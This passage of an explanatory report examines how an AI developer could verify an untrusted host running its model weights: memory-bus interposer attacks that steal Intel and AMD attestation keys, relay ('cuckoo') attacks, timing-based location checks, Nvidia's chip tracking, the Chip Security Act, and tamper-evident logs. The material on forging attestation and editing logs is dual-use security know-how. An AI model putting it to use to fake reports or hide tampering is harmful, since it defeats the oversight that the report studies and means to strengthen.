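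The first part of the attack uses a flaw in the chip's permanent code that AMD had disclosed in 2021. AMD's remedy worked against that flaw on its own, because an attacker who went back to the old firmware got only the old firmware's keys. The second part of the attack gets the seed itself, which defeats the repeated hashing. AMD acknowledged the first part and published a security brief about it. It told Shen and Qin that one of its experts saw no need to act on the second part, because an attacker must first exploit the older flaw.

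That reply is correct about the order of events but doesn't help a relying party much. According to Shen and Qin, nobody can change the permanent code in chips already sold, and a host can go back to the vulnerable firmware at any time. Their paper is a preprint, although the reply they reproduce doesn't dispute the result. A developer who distrusts its host should probably refuse Milan processors. Newer AMD generations have an extra check that defeats the first part of the attack.

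### Three attacks on the server's memory

The attacks of autumn 2025 all require someone to open the server and install an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory. The newest servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Protections attacked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
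| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | Theft of the attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Theft of Intel's certified key; on AMD, theft of a customer's signing key |

Researchers had attacked enclaves through the memory before. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) already counted a cloud provider's employees among the possible attackers. But *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier work put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. The new attacks are alarming mainly because even the amateur at the bottom of RAND's scale could afford the equipment.

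Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the Battering RAM device. An earlier attack by the same team had led Intel and AMD to issue software fixes. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the device got past those fixes by behaving normally while the server started up and interfering with the memory only afterwards. On Intel's machines, it let them read and change anything in SGX-protected memory. The timing is the worst part for a relying party, because the server can pass every start-up check with the device inside.

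WireTap, an attack by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads memory without changing it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the team broke Intel SGX's attestation mechanism with second-hand electronics. The extraction took under 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

Both attacks worked only on DDR4, so a developer could have avoided them by requiring newer servers. A few weeks later, most of the WireTap team published TEE.fail, which extended the method to DDR5. Chuang and colleagues extracted the certified key from Intel machines whose attestation status was "UpToDate", meaning that they had every security update. With that key, they could create their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report, using a computer with none of the protections the report described. A verifier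 that followed all the normal steps would accept the report.

They then tried this on dstack, a toolkit people use to run applications in confidential virtual machines. Using forged Intel reports and a genuine Nvidia report from another computer, they ran two dstack applications without any protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation. One was a front end for a language model, which is close to what the developer in California wants to run.

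The team's test of BuilderNet is perhaps the closest to the problem of a dishonest host. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system, relies on TDX so that users don't have to trust the people who run its machines. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract secret settings and trade ahead of users undetected.

Another test involved Secret Network, a cryptocurrency system whose machines all share one master key. The researchers obtained the key by attacking a single machine. An AI cluster could have the same weakness. If the developer gives hundreds of servers the same key to decrypt the weights, the host has to attack only one server to get it.

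The result was more limited on AMD machines, where Chuang and colleagues took a signing key from a program running in a confidential virtual machine but don't report taking AMD's attestation key. An older physical attack, described by Shen and Qin, exposed AMD's root secrets, but only in processors up to the Milan generation. On the evidence of these papers, a report from a recent AMD processor is harder to forge than one from an Intel processor.

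But the AMD report can be genuine while somebody reads secrets from the machine it describes. This can also compromise other records, such as an audit log that a developer's software signs inside the virtual machine so that the host can't add entries. If the host steals the signing key, it can write false entries with valid signatures.

These are all demonstrations by researchers, and none of them reports a real host doing the same. That is limited reassurance, because a host that forged reports successfully would leave the developer with no failed check to investigate. KU Leuven says that an attacker with physical access can use Battering RAM "without leaving any trace", which seems fair for the server itself. But someone would still have to reach the rack and open the machine, and the server would probably be off for a while. The badge log, the cameras or a gap in the audit log might contain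 evidence of this, although the host controls most of those records.

### Why the same data looks the same twice

All three attacks exploit the way current servers encrypt their memory. Suppose the processor stores data *m* at address *a*, using a secret key *k*. The encrypted result depends on those three things only:

*C* = *E<sub>k</sub>*(*a*, *m*)

The encryption is deterministic, which means that if the processor writes the same data *m* to the same address again, it gets the same ciphertext *C*. Somebody watching the memory can't read *m* directly but can see when a value repeats. If the data has few possible values, that is sometimes enough to work out the value.

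Intel's older version of SGX, for personal computers, added a fourth input, *n*, that changed with every write, so *E<sub>k</sub>*(*a*, *n*, *m*) changed too and repeated values no longer looked alike. The older version also protected the memory against replay, in which somebody puts back an old *C*. With the current method, an old *C* at the right address decrypts to the old data, and nothing marks it as out of date. A nonce prevents replay of attestation reports, but the current method has no equivalent for memory.

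Intel gave up the stronger method so that it could protect more memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, the amount rose from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A large AI model is far too large for 512 megabytes, so returning to the old design isn't a realistic option for the developer.

### Physical attacks when the host owns the building

Intel and AMD both responded that these attacks are out of scope. About WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against replay, so it didn't plan to list the problem in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the DDR5 attack doesn't change that position. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it had no plans to provide mitigations.

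Both companies had already set this limit. Intel cites its own 2021 paper, and AMD cites the technical paper on SEV-SNP. The limit makes sense for many customers. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company may worry about hackers, other tenants and a careless administrator, but be content to trust the cloud company with physical security.

The developer in California is in a different position because it wants evidence about the host, the company that controls physical access to the machines. The makers assume that the host keeps attackers away from the hardware. If the host is the suspected attacker, a valid report from an Intel machine can be trusted only if the host is honest about physical access, which is what the developer was hoping to check.

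How much this matters depends on the adversary. A lone technician would need time alone with an open server and would have to explain why it went offline. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. A technician may not have that control. An administrator and a guard working together would have the passwords and physical access.

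Management faces almost none of these obstacles. It owns and administers the servers, and it can schedule the downtime. It could even fit an interposer before a server goes into the rack, when the developer has no cameras on the server and no reason to ask about it. The UN's scientific advisers doubted that confidential computing could withstand every state, and TEE.fail suggests that even a small company could defeat some of it.

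Management doesn't have to attack the server in rack 14 either. A key taken from any suitable Intel machine, in an office or a rented room, can sign a report that passes the standard checks. The badge log and video for Hall 2 would be accurate but wouldn't show the attack, because it happened elsewhere.

The developer can make this harder by keeping a list of the processors it expects. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that the maker's certificates tie each attestation key to an identification number unique to that processor. The developer would reject a report signed with a key from the office machine, because it would carry a number that isn't on the list. The host could still steal the key from a server on the list, but it would have to open a machine that the developer knows about.

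Intel similarly recommends that relying parties understand the physical protection of the machines they trust, and says that owners can identify which machines they control. Sakurai proposes certificates in which an organisation vouches for its own processors. These ideas work against an impostor who passes off a machine at home as one in a well-guarded data centre. But Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. If the host signs the certificate, the developer learns only that the server belongs to the host, which the developer already knew.

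Colocation reduces the risk of forgery somewhat, because the developer owns the server and can inspect it before installation. The host's staff can still reach the server afterwards, though a sealed enclosure would show if they had.

### Can the maker cancel a stolen key?

Makers can revoke a certificate by adding it to a published list, and a careful verifier checks that list before accepting a report. This works well for a key known to be stolen.

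Somebody has to report the theft to the maker before it can revoke the key, and Sakurai warns that the maker may then take time to act. A host that has stolen a key from its own server won't report it, and the developer sees only valid attestation reports. Neither Intel's notices on the three attacks nor AMD's bulletin on TEE.fail mentions revoking any keys.

The makers could in theory revoke every key that might be at risk. Chuang and colleagues say their results affect nearly all the server products of this type then on sale, so revoking them all would switch off attestation for most of the makers' customers. The makers are very unlikely to do that over an attack they consider out of scope.

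Updates are normally the less disruptive remedy. The maker repairs the flaw, raises the version number and marks older versions as out of date, and nobody has to identify individual stolen keys. But the Intel machines in the TEE.fail experiments were already up to date, and Intel has indicated that an update can't change how the processor encrypts memory. On AMD's Milan processors, someone with the root seed can derive the key for the next version before AMD publishes that version.

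Revoking a key also casts doubt on the reports it has already signed. Suppose that in June Intel revokes the key of the server in rack 14, and the developer has a valid report from every day since January, each with a fresh nonce. Reports from before the host took the key are still good evidence and later ones are worthless, but they look the same, and the developer usually can't tell when the key was taken.

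A developer can remove a processor from its own list as soon as it has doubts, for example after an unexplained outage, without waiting for the maker to act. It then stops sending that server the decryption key. The developer may be wrong about the cause of the outage, but a replacement server costs far less than the weights are worth.

### Newer hardware and the attacks of 2026

There is no full fix yet. Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks through the memory to remain practical for the foreseeable future.

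Some newer Intel processors, the 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, have an optional integrity mode that offers a partial defence. Intel says the mode gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory addresses. Intel doesn't make the same claim for attacks that only observe memory, and it lists both processor families among those TEE.fail covers.

AMD's newest servers have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from seeing a customer's encrypted memory. This is a useful defence against an administrator working through software, but TEE.fail shows a successful attack using an interposer, which reads the same encrypted data on its way to the memory.

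Researchers also keep finding software flaws. Besides their own attack, Shen and Qin list two others from 2026, Fabricked and StackWarp, which undermine the protection of AMD's confidential virtual machines. AMD has generally dealt with such flaws through updates that raise the version number. Attestation was designed for this case, since the developer can demand a report with the new version and withhold the decryption key until the host has installed the update.

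## Can a genuine attestation report come from the wrong machine or place?

A host can mislead the developer without stealing any keys by using a relay, in which an uncompromised machine answers the challenge while the work runs on a different one. The report has a valid signature and a fresh nonce, and every field is accurate, but it describes a machine that isn't running the work.

### The cuckoo attack

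In 2008 the computer scientist Bryan Parno, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, named this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that leaves its eggs in other birds' nests. He was writing about the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a cheap security chip found in many ordinary computers. The maker gives each TPM a certificate showing that it is genuine, but the certificate doesn't identify the computer it is in. The attack takes four steps:

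1. A user sends a nonce to the computer in front of her and asks its TPM for a signed report.
2. Malicious software on that computer forwards the request to a second computer, which belongs to the attacker and has its own genuine TPM.
3. The second computer is running approved software, so its TPM signs a favourable and truthful report.
4. The malicious software hands the report to the user, who now trusts the first computer.

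Parno wrote out the user's reasoning as formal rules and found that they led to a contradiction, with the same computer both trusted and untrusted. He traced the fault to one rule. In simplified notation, with *t* for a chip and *c* for a computer, the rule is:

Presents(*c*, *t*) → On(*t*, *c*)

In other words, the user assumes that whatever chip a computer presents as its own really is inside it. One of Parno's repairs brings in a person *p*:

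Trusted(*p*) and Vouches(*p*, *t*, *c*) → On(*t*, *c*)

This is sound, but the user now has to find someone who knows which chip is in which computer and has no reason to lie about it.

The developer in California is in a worse position than Parno's user, who could see her computer and, Parno assumed, rely on its physical security. The developer can't see rack 14, and the host it wants to check controls both the rack and the network that carries the challenge.

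### Tying the report to a connection

The developer can make a relay much less useful by tying the report to an encrypted connection. The software in the confidential virtual machine creates a new key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. It then requests a report containing *H*(*K*, *n*), a hash of the public key *K* and the developer's nonce *n*. Once the report passes the developer's checks, the developer uses *K* to encrypt whatever it sends, such as the key that unlocks the weights.

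Suppose the host relays the challenge from rack 14 to an uncompromised machine in rack 20. The developer receives rack 20's public key, so only rack 20 can read the reply. The host can't run the weights on rack 14, and rack 20 is running software that the developer approved.

This works only if the secrets in rack 20 cannot be extracted. Parno warned that a TPM in an attacker's possession does not guarantee this, and the memory attacks of 2025 raise the same doubt about modern servers. The host chooses where to relay the challenge, so it would presumably choose a machine it had already opened.

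The results must also come back over the same connection. Otherwise, rack 20 could answer the challenge while rack 14 did the work with software the host chose. The method doesn't help an export-control agency, because a machine can protect its secrets even in the wrong country.

### Who can vouch for the chip's address?

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, illustrates how little a report reveals about a machine's location. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and the author, who works at a company that builds on this technology, points out that anyone can run that firmware on suitable Intel hardware in a basement. The resulting report looks exactly like one from a Google data centre, because Google doesn't sign a statement that the processor is in its building.

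Microsoft's and Amazon's confidential machines come with a signature from the cloud company, which helps a developer who trusts that company and fears an impostor. Intel has published a similar mechanism that any host could use, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The host signs a statement that it controls the processor with a particular identification number. If somebody resets the processor to its factory state, the number changes and the old statement no longer applies. According to the post, Intel hadn't yet released the tools for this, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

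The host or cloud company vouches for itself, as with the certificates Sakurai proposes. A dishonest host could sign a statement that a processor is in rack 14, then move the processor the following week.

Proof of Cloud, a project that gained support after TEE.fail, uses outside witnesses instead. It shares its name with the paper by Rezabek and colleagues and has three planned levels:

| Level | How it ties a chip to a provider | Working at the time of the post? |
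|---|---|---|
| 1 | People verify that particular hardware is under the provider's control | Yes |
| 2 | Cryptography links the processor's report to a TPM | No |
| 3 | Continuous monitoring | No |

The second level is the most interesting for a developer, because its designers assume the host's hypervisor may be malicious. The first level is slow because somebody has to verify each processor. In its charter, the project also promises a public log of verified hardware, but outsiders couldn't yet search it.

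A witness who is physically present can also be fooled by the cuckoo attack. If they plug a laptop into rack 14 and ask for a report, software on the server could relay the request to another machine. Parno suggested that makers print a fingerprint of the chip's key on the case, but admitted that an attacker could replace or cover it. That is a serious weakness, given the sticker-swapping alleged in the American server case. He preferred a special socket connected directly to the security chip, but thought manufacturers were unlikely to add one.

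In a colocation building, the developer can list its own processors before shipping them, but it still needs evidence that the machines stayed where it sent them.

### What can the delay prove?

Timing offers some evidence about place without asking anyone to vouch for it. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and a challenge has to go out and come back. If a reply takes *t* milliseconds and the chip spends at least *p* of them on signing, the chip's greatest possible distance in kilometres is:

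*d* = 100 × (*t* − *p*)

Ignoring signing time, a reply within 1 ms over fibre means the responder is within 100 km. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 km.

The host can add delay but can't remove it. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because the network may be congested or the cable may take an indirect route.

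A response-time check depends heavily on where the verifier measures from. Singapore is roughly 13,600 km from San Francisco and Shenzhen about 11,100 km, so a chip in Shenzhen could answer a challenge from California sooner than one in Singapore. To confirm that a chip is in Singapore, the verifier needs its own server there, outside the host's control. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from Shenzhen over fibre would take at least 26 ms, and a reply within 5 ms would rule Shenzhen out.

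| Question | Extra distance | Extra round trip | Can timing settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chip in Singapore or Shenzhen? | 2,600 km | 26 ms | Probably, with a server in Singapore |
| Is it in this building or one across the city? | 10 km | 0.1 ms | Only under very good conditions |
| Is it in rack 14 or rack 20? | 20 m | 0.0002 ms | No |

Timing is therefore much more useful to an export-control agency than to the developer, whose host could relay the challenge within the same hall.

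Variation in signing time can prevent a verifier from judging a chip's distance by how quickly it replies. Parno found that the TPMs of 2008 took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times. Newer chips may be much faster. The verifier could subtract a predictable delay of any length, but not one that varies unpredictably. If signing takes anywhere from 480 to 530 ms, a reply after 530 ms could come from a nearby chip that took 530 ms to sign or from one 5,000 km away that took 480 ms.

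Cryptographers have a way round this, called distance bounding. The chip first commits to a string of secret random bits without revealing them. The verifier then sends one random bit at a time, and the chip immediately returns a bit that depends on both the verifier's bit and its own. The verifier times these replies, but not the final step, in which the chip reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the exchange. A relay near the verifier has to guess each reply, with a one-in-two chance of being caught, so it gets through 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. But the quick replies have to come from inside the chip that holds the key, so the chip would probably have to be designed for this purpose.

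Simpler delay tests already exist, and Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions demonstrations on Nvidia's H100 chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe location checks as a cheap way for honest owners to show that they still have their chips, but warn that such mechanisms may need protection against tampering by states. If a host extracts a chip's key, it can leave a computer with that key in the approved building and send the chip anywhere.

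### When 9,950 of 10,000 chips report

Relays concern the machines that answer. A relying party also has to think about those that don't, including machines it has never heard of.

Suppose a chip maker delivers 10,000 chips to a host and receives valid reports from 9,950 of them every day. Each chip signs with its own key, so the host can't use one chip to produce another's report unless it has stolen a key. The other 50 chips, enough to fill about six eight-chip servers, may be broken, switched off or stored as spares, or the host may have sold them.

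The percentage of chips that aren't reporting is little help by itself. If 1% are normally out of service, the maker would expect about 100 not to report on any given day, so the loss of 50 wouldn't stand out. It is more useful to know which chips aren't reporting. Broken chips should come back for repair, and a chip that hasn't reported for three months needs an explanation.

The list also makes an inspection more efficient. An inspector who picks 100 of the 10,000 chips at random has only about a 40% chance of including even one of the missing 50. Asking for those 50 by number is a much faster way to find out whether they are there. The inspector should have each chip switched on and made to sign a fresh challenge, because the label could be on a replica.

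A full set of 10,000 reports accounts for every chip on the list but can miss chips that were never listed. The host may have bought another 500 through a reseller and put them in the next hall, and no enrolled chip can report that they exist. The maker can compare the list with its own sales records, but this won't help much if the extra chips passed through several owners. The developer is in a worse position, since one unlisted server might be enough to run a stolen copy of its model, even if every listed machine is used as agreed.

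The chips that regulators worry about most have often changed hands several times. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that computers containing its chips had been smuggled into China. He traced them to "our customers’ customers’ customer", according to the Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang also said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, after some inspections of shipments were blocked. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

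### What does Nvidia's location software check?

Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia seems to have begun with a narrower rule. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

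World Journal's Chinese-language article *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* gives the most useful description of how the system works. The customer installs a small program on its servers. The program collects basic information about the GPUs and the servers around them and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The customer can then produce evidence of compliance for the Bureau of Industry and Security. The chips have no GPS receiver, and the system can't switch them off remotely.

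EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that Nvidia judges location from this server data and from communication delays. The delays are probably the stronger evidence if the GPU itself signs the reply. The host's administrators control the server that runs the program, so they may be able to alter ordinary data before it leaves. They couldn't alter a reply signed by the GPU, but they could relay the challenge to a GPU elsewhere and hope the delay went unnoticed.

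Coverage is the larger limitation. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The new requirement should raise the number of enrolled chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install the tool.

Nvidia will also carry out physical checks after delivery, which could reveal that listed chips have gone missing. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the rules or what happens to a customer that breaks them. The obvious penalty is to stop selling to that customer, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed, but this would do nothing about the chips already delivered.

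### The Chip Security Act in late 2026

Nvidia's requirement is company policy, but Congress may soon make something similar law. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. The original bill would have required chip makers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

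The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Its best chance is to pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Senate's version of the defence bill included it by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers without endorsing them. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a common text at the end of November. If they leave the Chip Security Act out, its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January.

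The March version of the Chip Security Act is looser than the talk of tracking suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, reads the bill as requiring only one of about four options, chosen by the Commerce Department. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

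The options differ greatly in what they would prove. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, lists three:

- Inspections can find missing chips and unlisted ones. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits needn't be random, so a host could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.
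- Company attestations are a company's own statements about its chips. Despite the name, they needn't involve any signature from a chip.
- Location pings require the GPU to signal where it is. They are the toughest option and would be open to the problems of relays, signing time and coverage.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. Its decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory suggests that some form of location check is feasible, but doesn't show how well the check would withstand a host trying to defeat it.

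The bill would require chip makers to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. That would help officials look for smuggled hardware, but a developer would probably still have to negotiate for access to the location results.

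## What do write-once storage and cryptographic logs add?

Write-once storage and cryptographic logs both protect a record after it is made. Write-once storage prevents changes to the record, while a cryptographic log allows changes but lets an outsider who kept the right information detect them. This protection matters to the developer in California because it will usually ask for a log weeks after the event, when the host's administrators have had plenty of time to edit the log.

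### Storage that refuses to delete

The oldest write-once storage makes physical marks that the device can't remove, such as laser burns on an optical disc or ink on paper. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a network computer so that an intruder couldn't delete its record. They add that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, so a log that has to survive on the host's premises needs write-once hardware.

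Many companies now use a software lock instead. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes the one in Amazon's cloud storage. When a host uploads a file, such as last night's badge log, the system can attach a date and refuse to delete the file any earlier. There are two modes:

| | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
|---|---|---|
| Can ordinary users delete the file early? | No | No |
| Can an administrator delete it early? | Yes, with a special permission | No |
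| Can anyone shorten the lock? | Yes, with the same permission | No |
| Can the account holder remove it some other way? | No other way needed | Only by deleting the whole account |

Governance mode would do little to stop a host from deleting logs. Amazon's web console sends the override by default, so an administrator with permission to bypass the lock could delete a locked log without noticing that it was locked.

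Compliance mode is much stronger because Amazon enforces it against its own customer. A host could still delete its account, but it would struggle to present that as routine. If the developer opens the account and lets the host only add files, the host can't delete the account.

A storage area may lock files for a year by default, but a file uploaded with its own one-day lock is locked for only one day, unless the account has a rule that sets a longer minimum. A host can also upload a second file with the same name as a locked log. Amazon keeps both versions, and an ordinary delete command only places a marker on top of the locked one. Developers should ask for the full list of versions, because if they open only the latest, they may see an edited log or none at all.

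### How stockbrokers keep their records

Finance has the most mature rules on write-once records. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, governs how stockbrokers preserve their records. Its electronic storage provisions, which date from 1997, required brokers to keep electronic records in a write-once format. The provisions still mentioned microfilm and CD-ROMs 25 years later, as the National Law Review notes.

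Brokers had long seen little benefit in write-once storage, according to Davis Polk (2022). In 2022 the SEC decided to let them either keep using it or use a system that allows changes but can recreate the original record. Such a system must also record when somebody created, changed or deleted a record and, where applicable, who did it (Mondaq, *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers*). The change took effect on 3 January 2023 (Ascensus, *SEC Final Rule on Broker-Dealer Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*).

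The alternative is reasonable for brokers but would be a poor model for a data-centre contract. The broker's own software keeps the audit trail, so an administrator with enough control of that software might alter both the record and the trail. The SEC can inspect and punish a broker, but a developer can't do that to a host. The other party to a trade also normally has its own record of it, while a door opening in a data centre may leave no record outside the building.

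Such a contract would need careful wording. Under the 2022 amendments, the audit trail covers only final records, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). A broker has to keep a daily list of its trades, for example, but needn't track each update to the list during the day. A host with the same terms could treat its badge log as a draft until midnight, leaving the 02:14 entry open to changes for nearly 22 hours.

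Brokers used to need an outside company that could download their records and had promised to give regulators access. Since the amendments, one of the broker's own executives can take on this responsibility instead, according to Forvis Mazars' *SEC Updates Broker Dealer Record Keeping Rules*. The developer would do better to copy the older rule, because an executive of the host is part of the management the developer is trying to check.

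### What a lock can't protect

Write-once storage protects a log entry only after the entry reaches it. Before then, an administrator may be able to intercept the entry in a queue. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes two research systems, HardLog and OmniLog, that prevent this by sending each event, as it happens, to a separate device with non-rewritable storage. The server has to wait for the device every time, which slows the server considerably under heavy use.

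If the device is in the host's building, the host can also destroy it and report an accident, or burn a new disc with an edited log and put the old label on it. A hash held outside the building would expose the replacement but wouldn't bring back the original. Crosby and Wallach write in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that the security of any write-only appliance depends on its operating correctly, and here the host operates it.

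Any lock with an end date depends on a clock. Suppose a host runs its own storage and locks badge logs for 90 days. If an administrator can move the storage system's clock forward by 91 days, the lock on yesterday's log expires and they can delete it. They could instead set the clock back by 80 days before a log arrives and correct it afterwards, leaving only ten days of protection. A storage maker can prevent this by adding a second clock that administrators can't set. Amazon counts a default lock from the file's creation time, but a host that rents Amazon's storage doesn't control Amazon's clock.

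### Hash chains and checkpoints

In a hash chain, the simplest cryptographic log, the server computes a hash for entry *m<sub>i</sub>* from the entry and the previous hash:

*h<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(*h<sub>i−1</sub>*, *m<sub>i</sub>*)

Suppose last night's badge log has 500 entries and the 02:14 visit is entry 212. If someone changes only that entry, *h*<sub>212</sub> and every later value no longer match. As with a single hash, though, the host can recompute those 289 values in well under a second and produce a consistent chain. *Traceable World State* (2026), which uses a hash chain for robots' records, warns that someone who can replace the whole log and every outside checkpoint can build a new chain that is just as consistent as the original.

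The developer therefore needs a checkpoint, which is a signed hash of the whole log at one moment, held by someone outside the host's control. If the developer received *h*<sub>300</sub> at 03:00, the edited log will give a different value for entry 300. A checkpoint contains only one 32-byte hash and a signature, so the developer can collect thousands without seeing any of the host's entries.

The host can still freely edit whatever it has added since the last checkpoint. If it sends checkpoints every hour, on the hour, it has 46 minutes to change an entry logged at 02:14. Sending them every minute would leave it less than a minute, although the checkpoints have to travel over the host's network.

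The checkpoint's location also matters. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) suggests storing it in a hardware security module, a TPM or a remote append-only store. The first two may work well for a company that fears intruders, but for a developer that distrusts the host, a chip inside the host's building is a much weaker choice than a remote store.

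### Keys that change every minute

Checkpoints work best when the logging machine has a reliable outside connection. In the 1990s many machines lacked one, so cryptographers looked for ways to protect a log until its owner could collect it. Bellare and Yee defined the main idea, forward security, in 1997, and Schneier and Kelsey published a similar design the following year.

Both designs use a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that a machine computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the key can check tags but can also create them. The machine regularly replaces its key with a hash of that key and destroys the old one.

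Suppose the host's badge server starts a log at 14:00 with the key *K*<sub>0</sub>, which the developer also has. Every minute the server computes *K<sub>n+1</sub>* = *H*(*K<sub>n</sub>*) and deletes *K<sub>n</sub>*, so it tags the entries from 14:03 with *K*<sub>3</sub>. An intruder takes over the server at 14:07:30 and finds *K*<sub>7</sub>. The intruder can hash it to get *K*<sub>8</sub> and every later key, but can't work backwards to *K*<sub>6</sub>. The table compares this intruder with a host that copied the first key.

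| Entries from | Key | Intruder who arrives at 14:07:30 | Host that copied *K*<sub>0</sub> at 14:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 to 14:06 | *K*<sub>0</sub> to *K*<sub>6</sub> | Can delete entries but not forge replacements | Can rewrite them |
| 14:07 | *K*<sub>7</sub> | Can rewrite them | Can rewrite them |
| 14:08 onwards | *K*<sub>8</sub> and later | Can write anything | Can write anything |

The intruder benefits from the 14:07 row because the first signs of the break-in may date from 14:07:10. Schneier and Kelsey reduce this problem by changing the key after every entry.

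The host, however, can change an entry from 14:03 by hashing *K*<sub>0</sub> three times to get *K*<sub>3</sub>, editing the entry, and recomputing the tags from that point onwards. When the developer checks the log with its own copy of *K*<sub>0</sub>, every tag is correct.

In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the trusted computer can send the first key to the logging machine, or the logging machine can generate the key and send it to the trusted computer. Either way, the key is on the logging machine for a short time, and the host may be able to copy it. Their list of uses includes a log of people entering a secured area, and a computer whose owner might want to "rewrite history". The design suits those cases only if the owner can't obtain the keys. Travis H. (2006), in *Interesting bit of a quote*, quotes Kelsey's caveat that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the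 logs are written".

The developer could supply a sealed device that holds the keys, or keep them in a confidential virtual machine, though the memory attacks of 2025 cast doubt on the second option. An outside checkpoint is more dependable. If the developer received the chain's latest value at 14:05, the host can't change the 14:03 entry without causing a mismatch with that value, even if it has every key.

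Schneier and Kelsey also propose that separate machines record each other's latest chain values. This does little if the host runs all the machines, but in a colocation building, the developer's own server could exchange values with the host's badge server every few minutes. To change an old badge entry unnoticed, the host would then have to alter the developer's log as well.

### Cutting off the end of a log

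An intruder usually wants to remove the most recent log entries because they show the break-in. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik call this the truncation attack and explain why the earlier designs fail to detect it.

Suppose a log has 500 entries and the last four show an intruder logging in. If the intruder deletes those four, the other 496 still form an unbroken chain with valid tags. The developer can detect the deletion only if it knows the log should have 500 entries.

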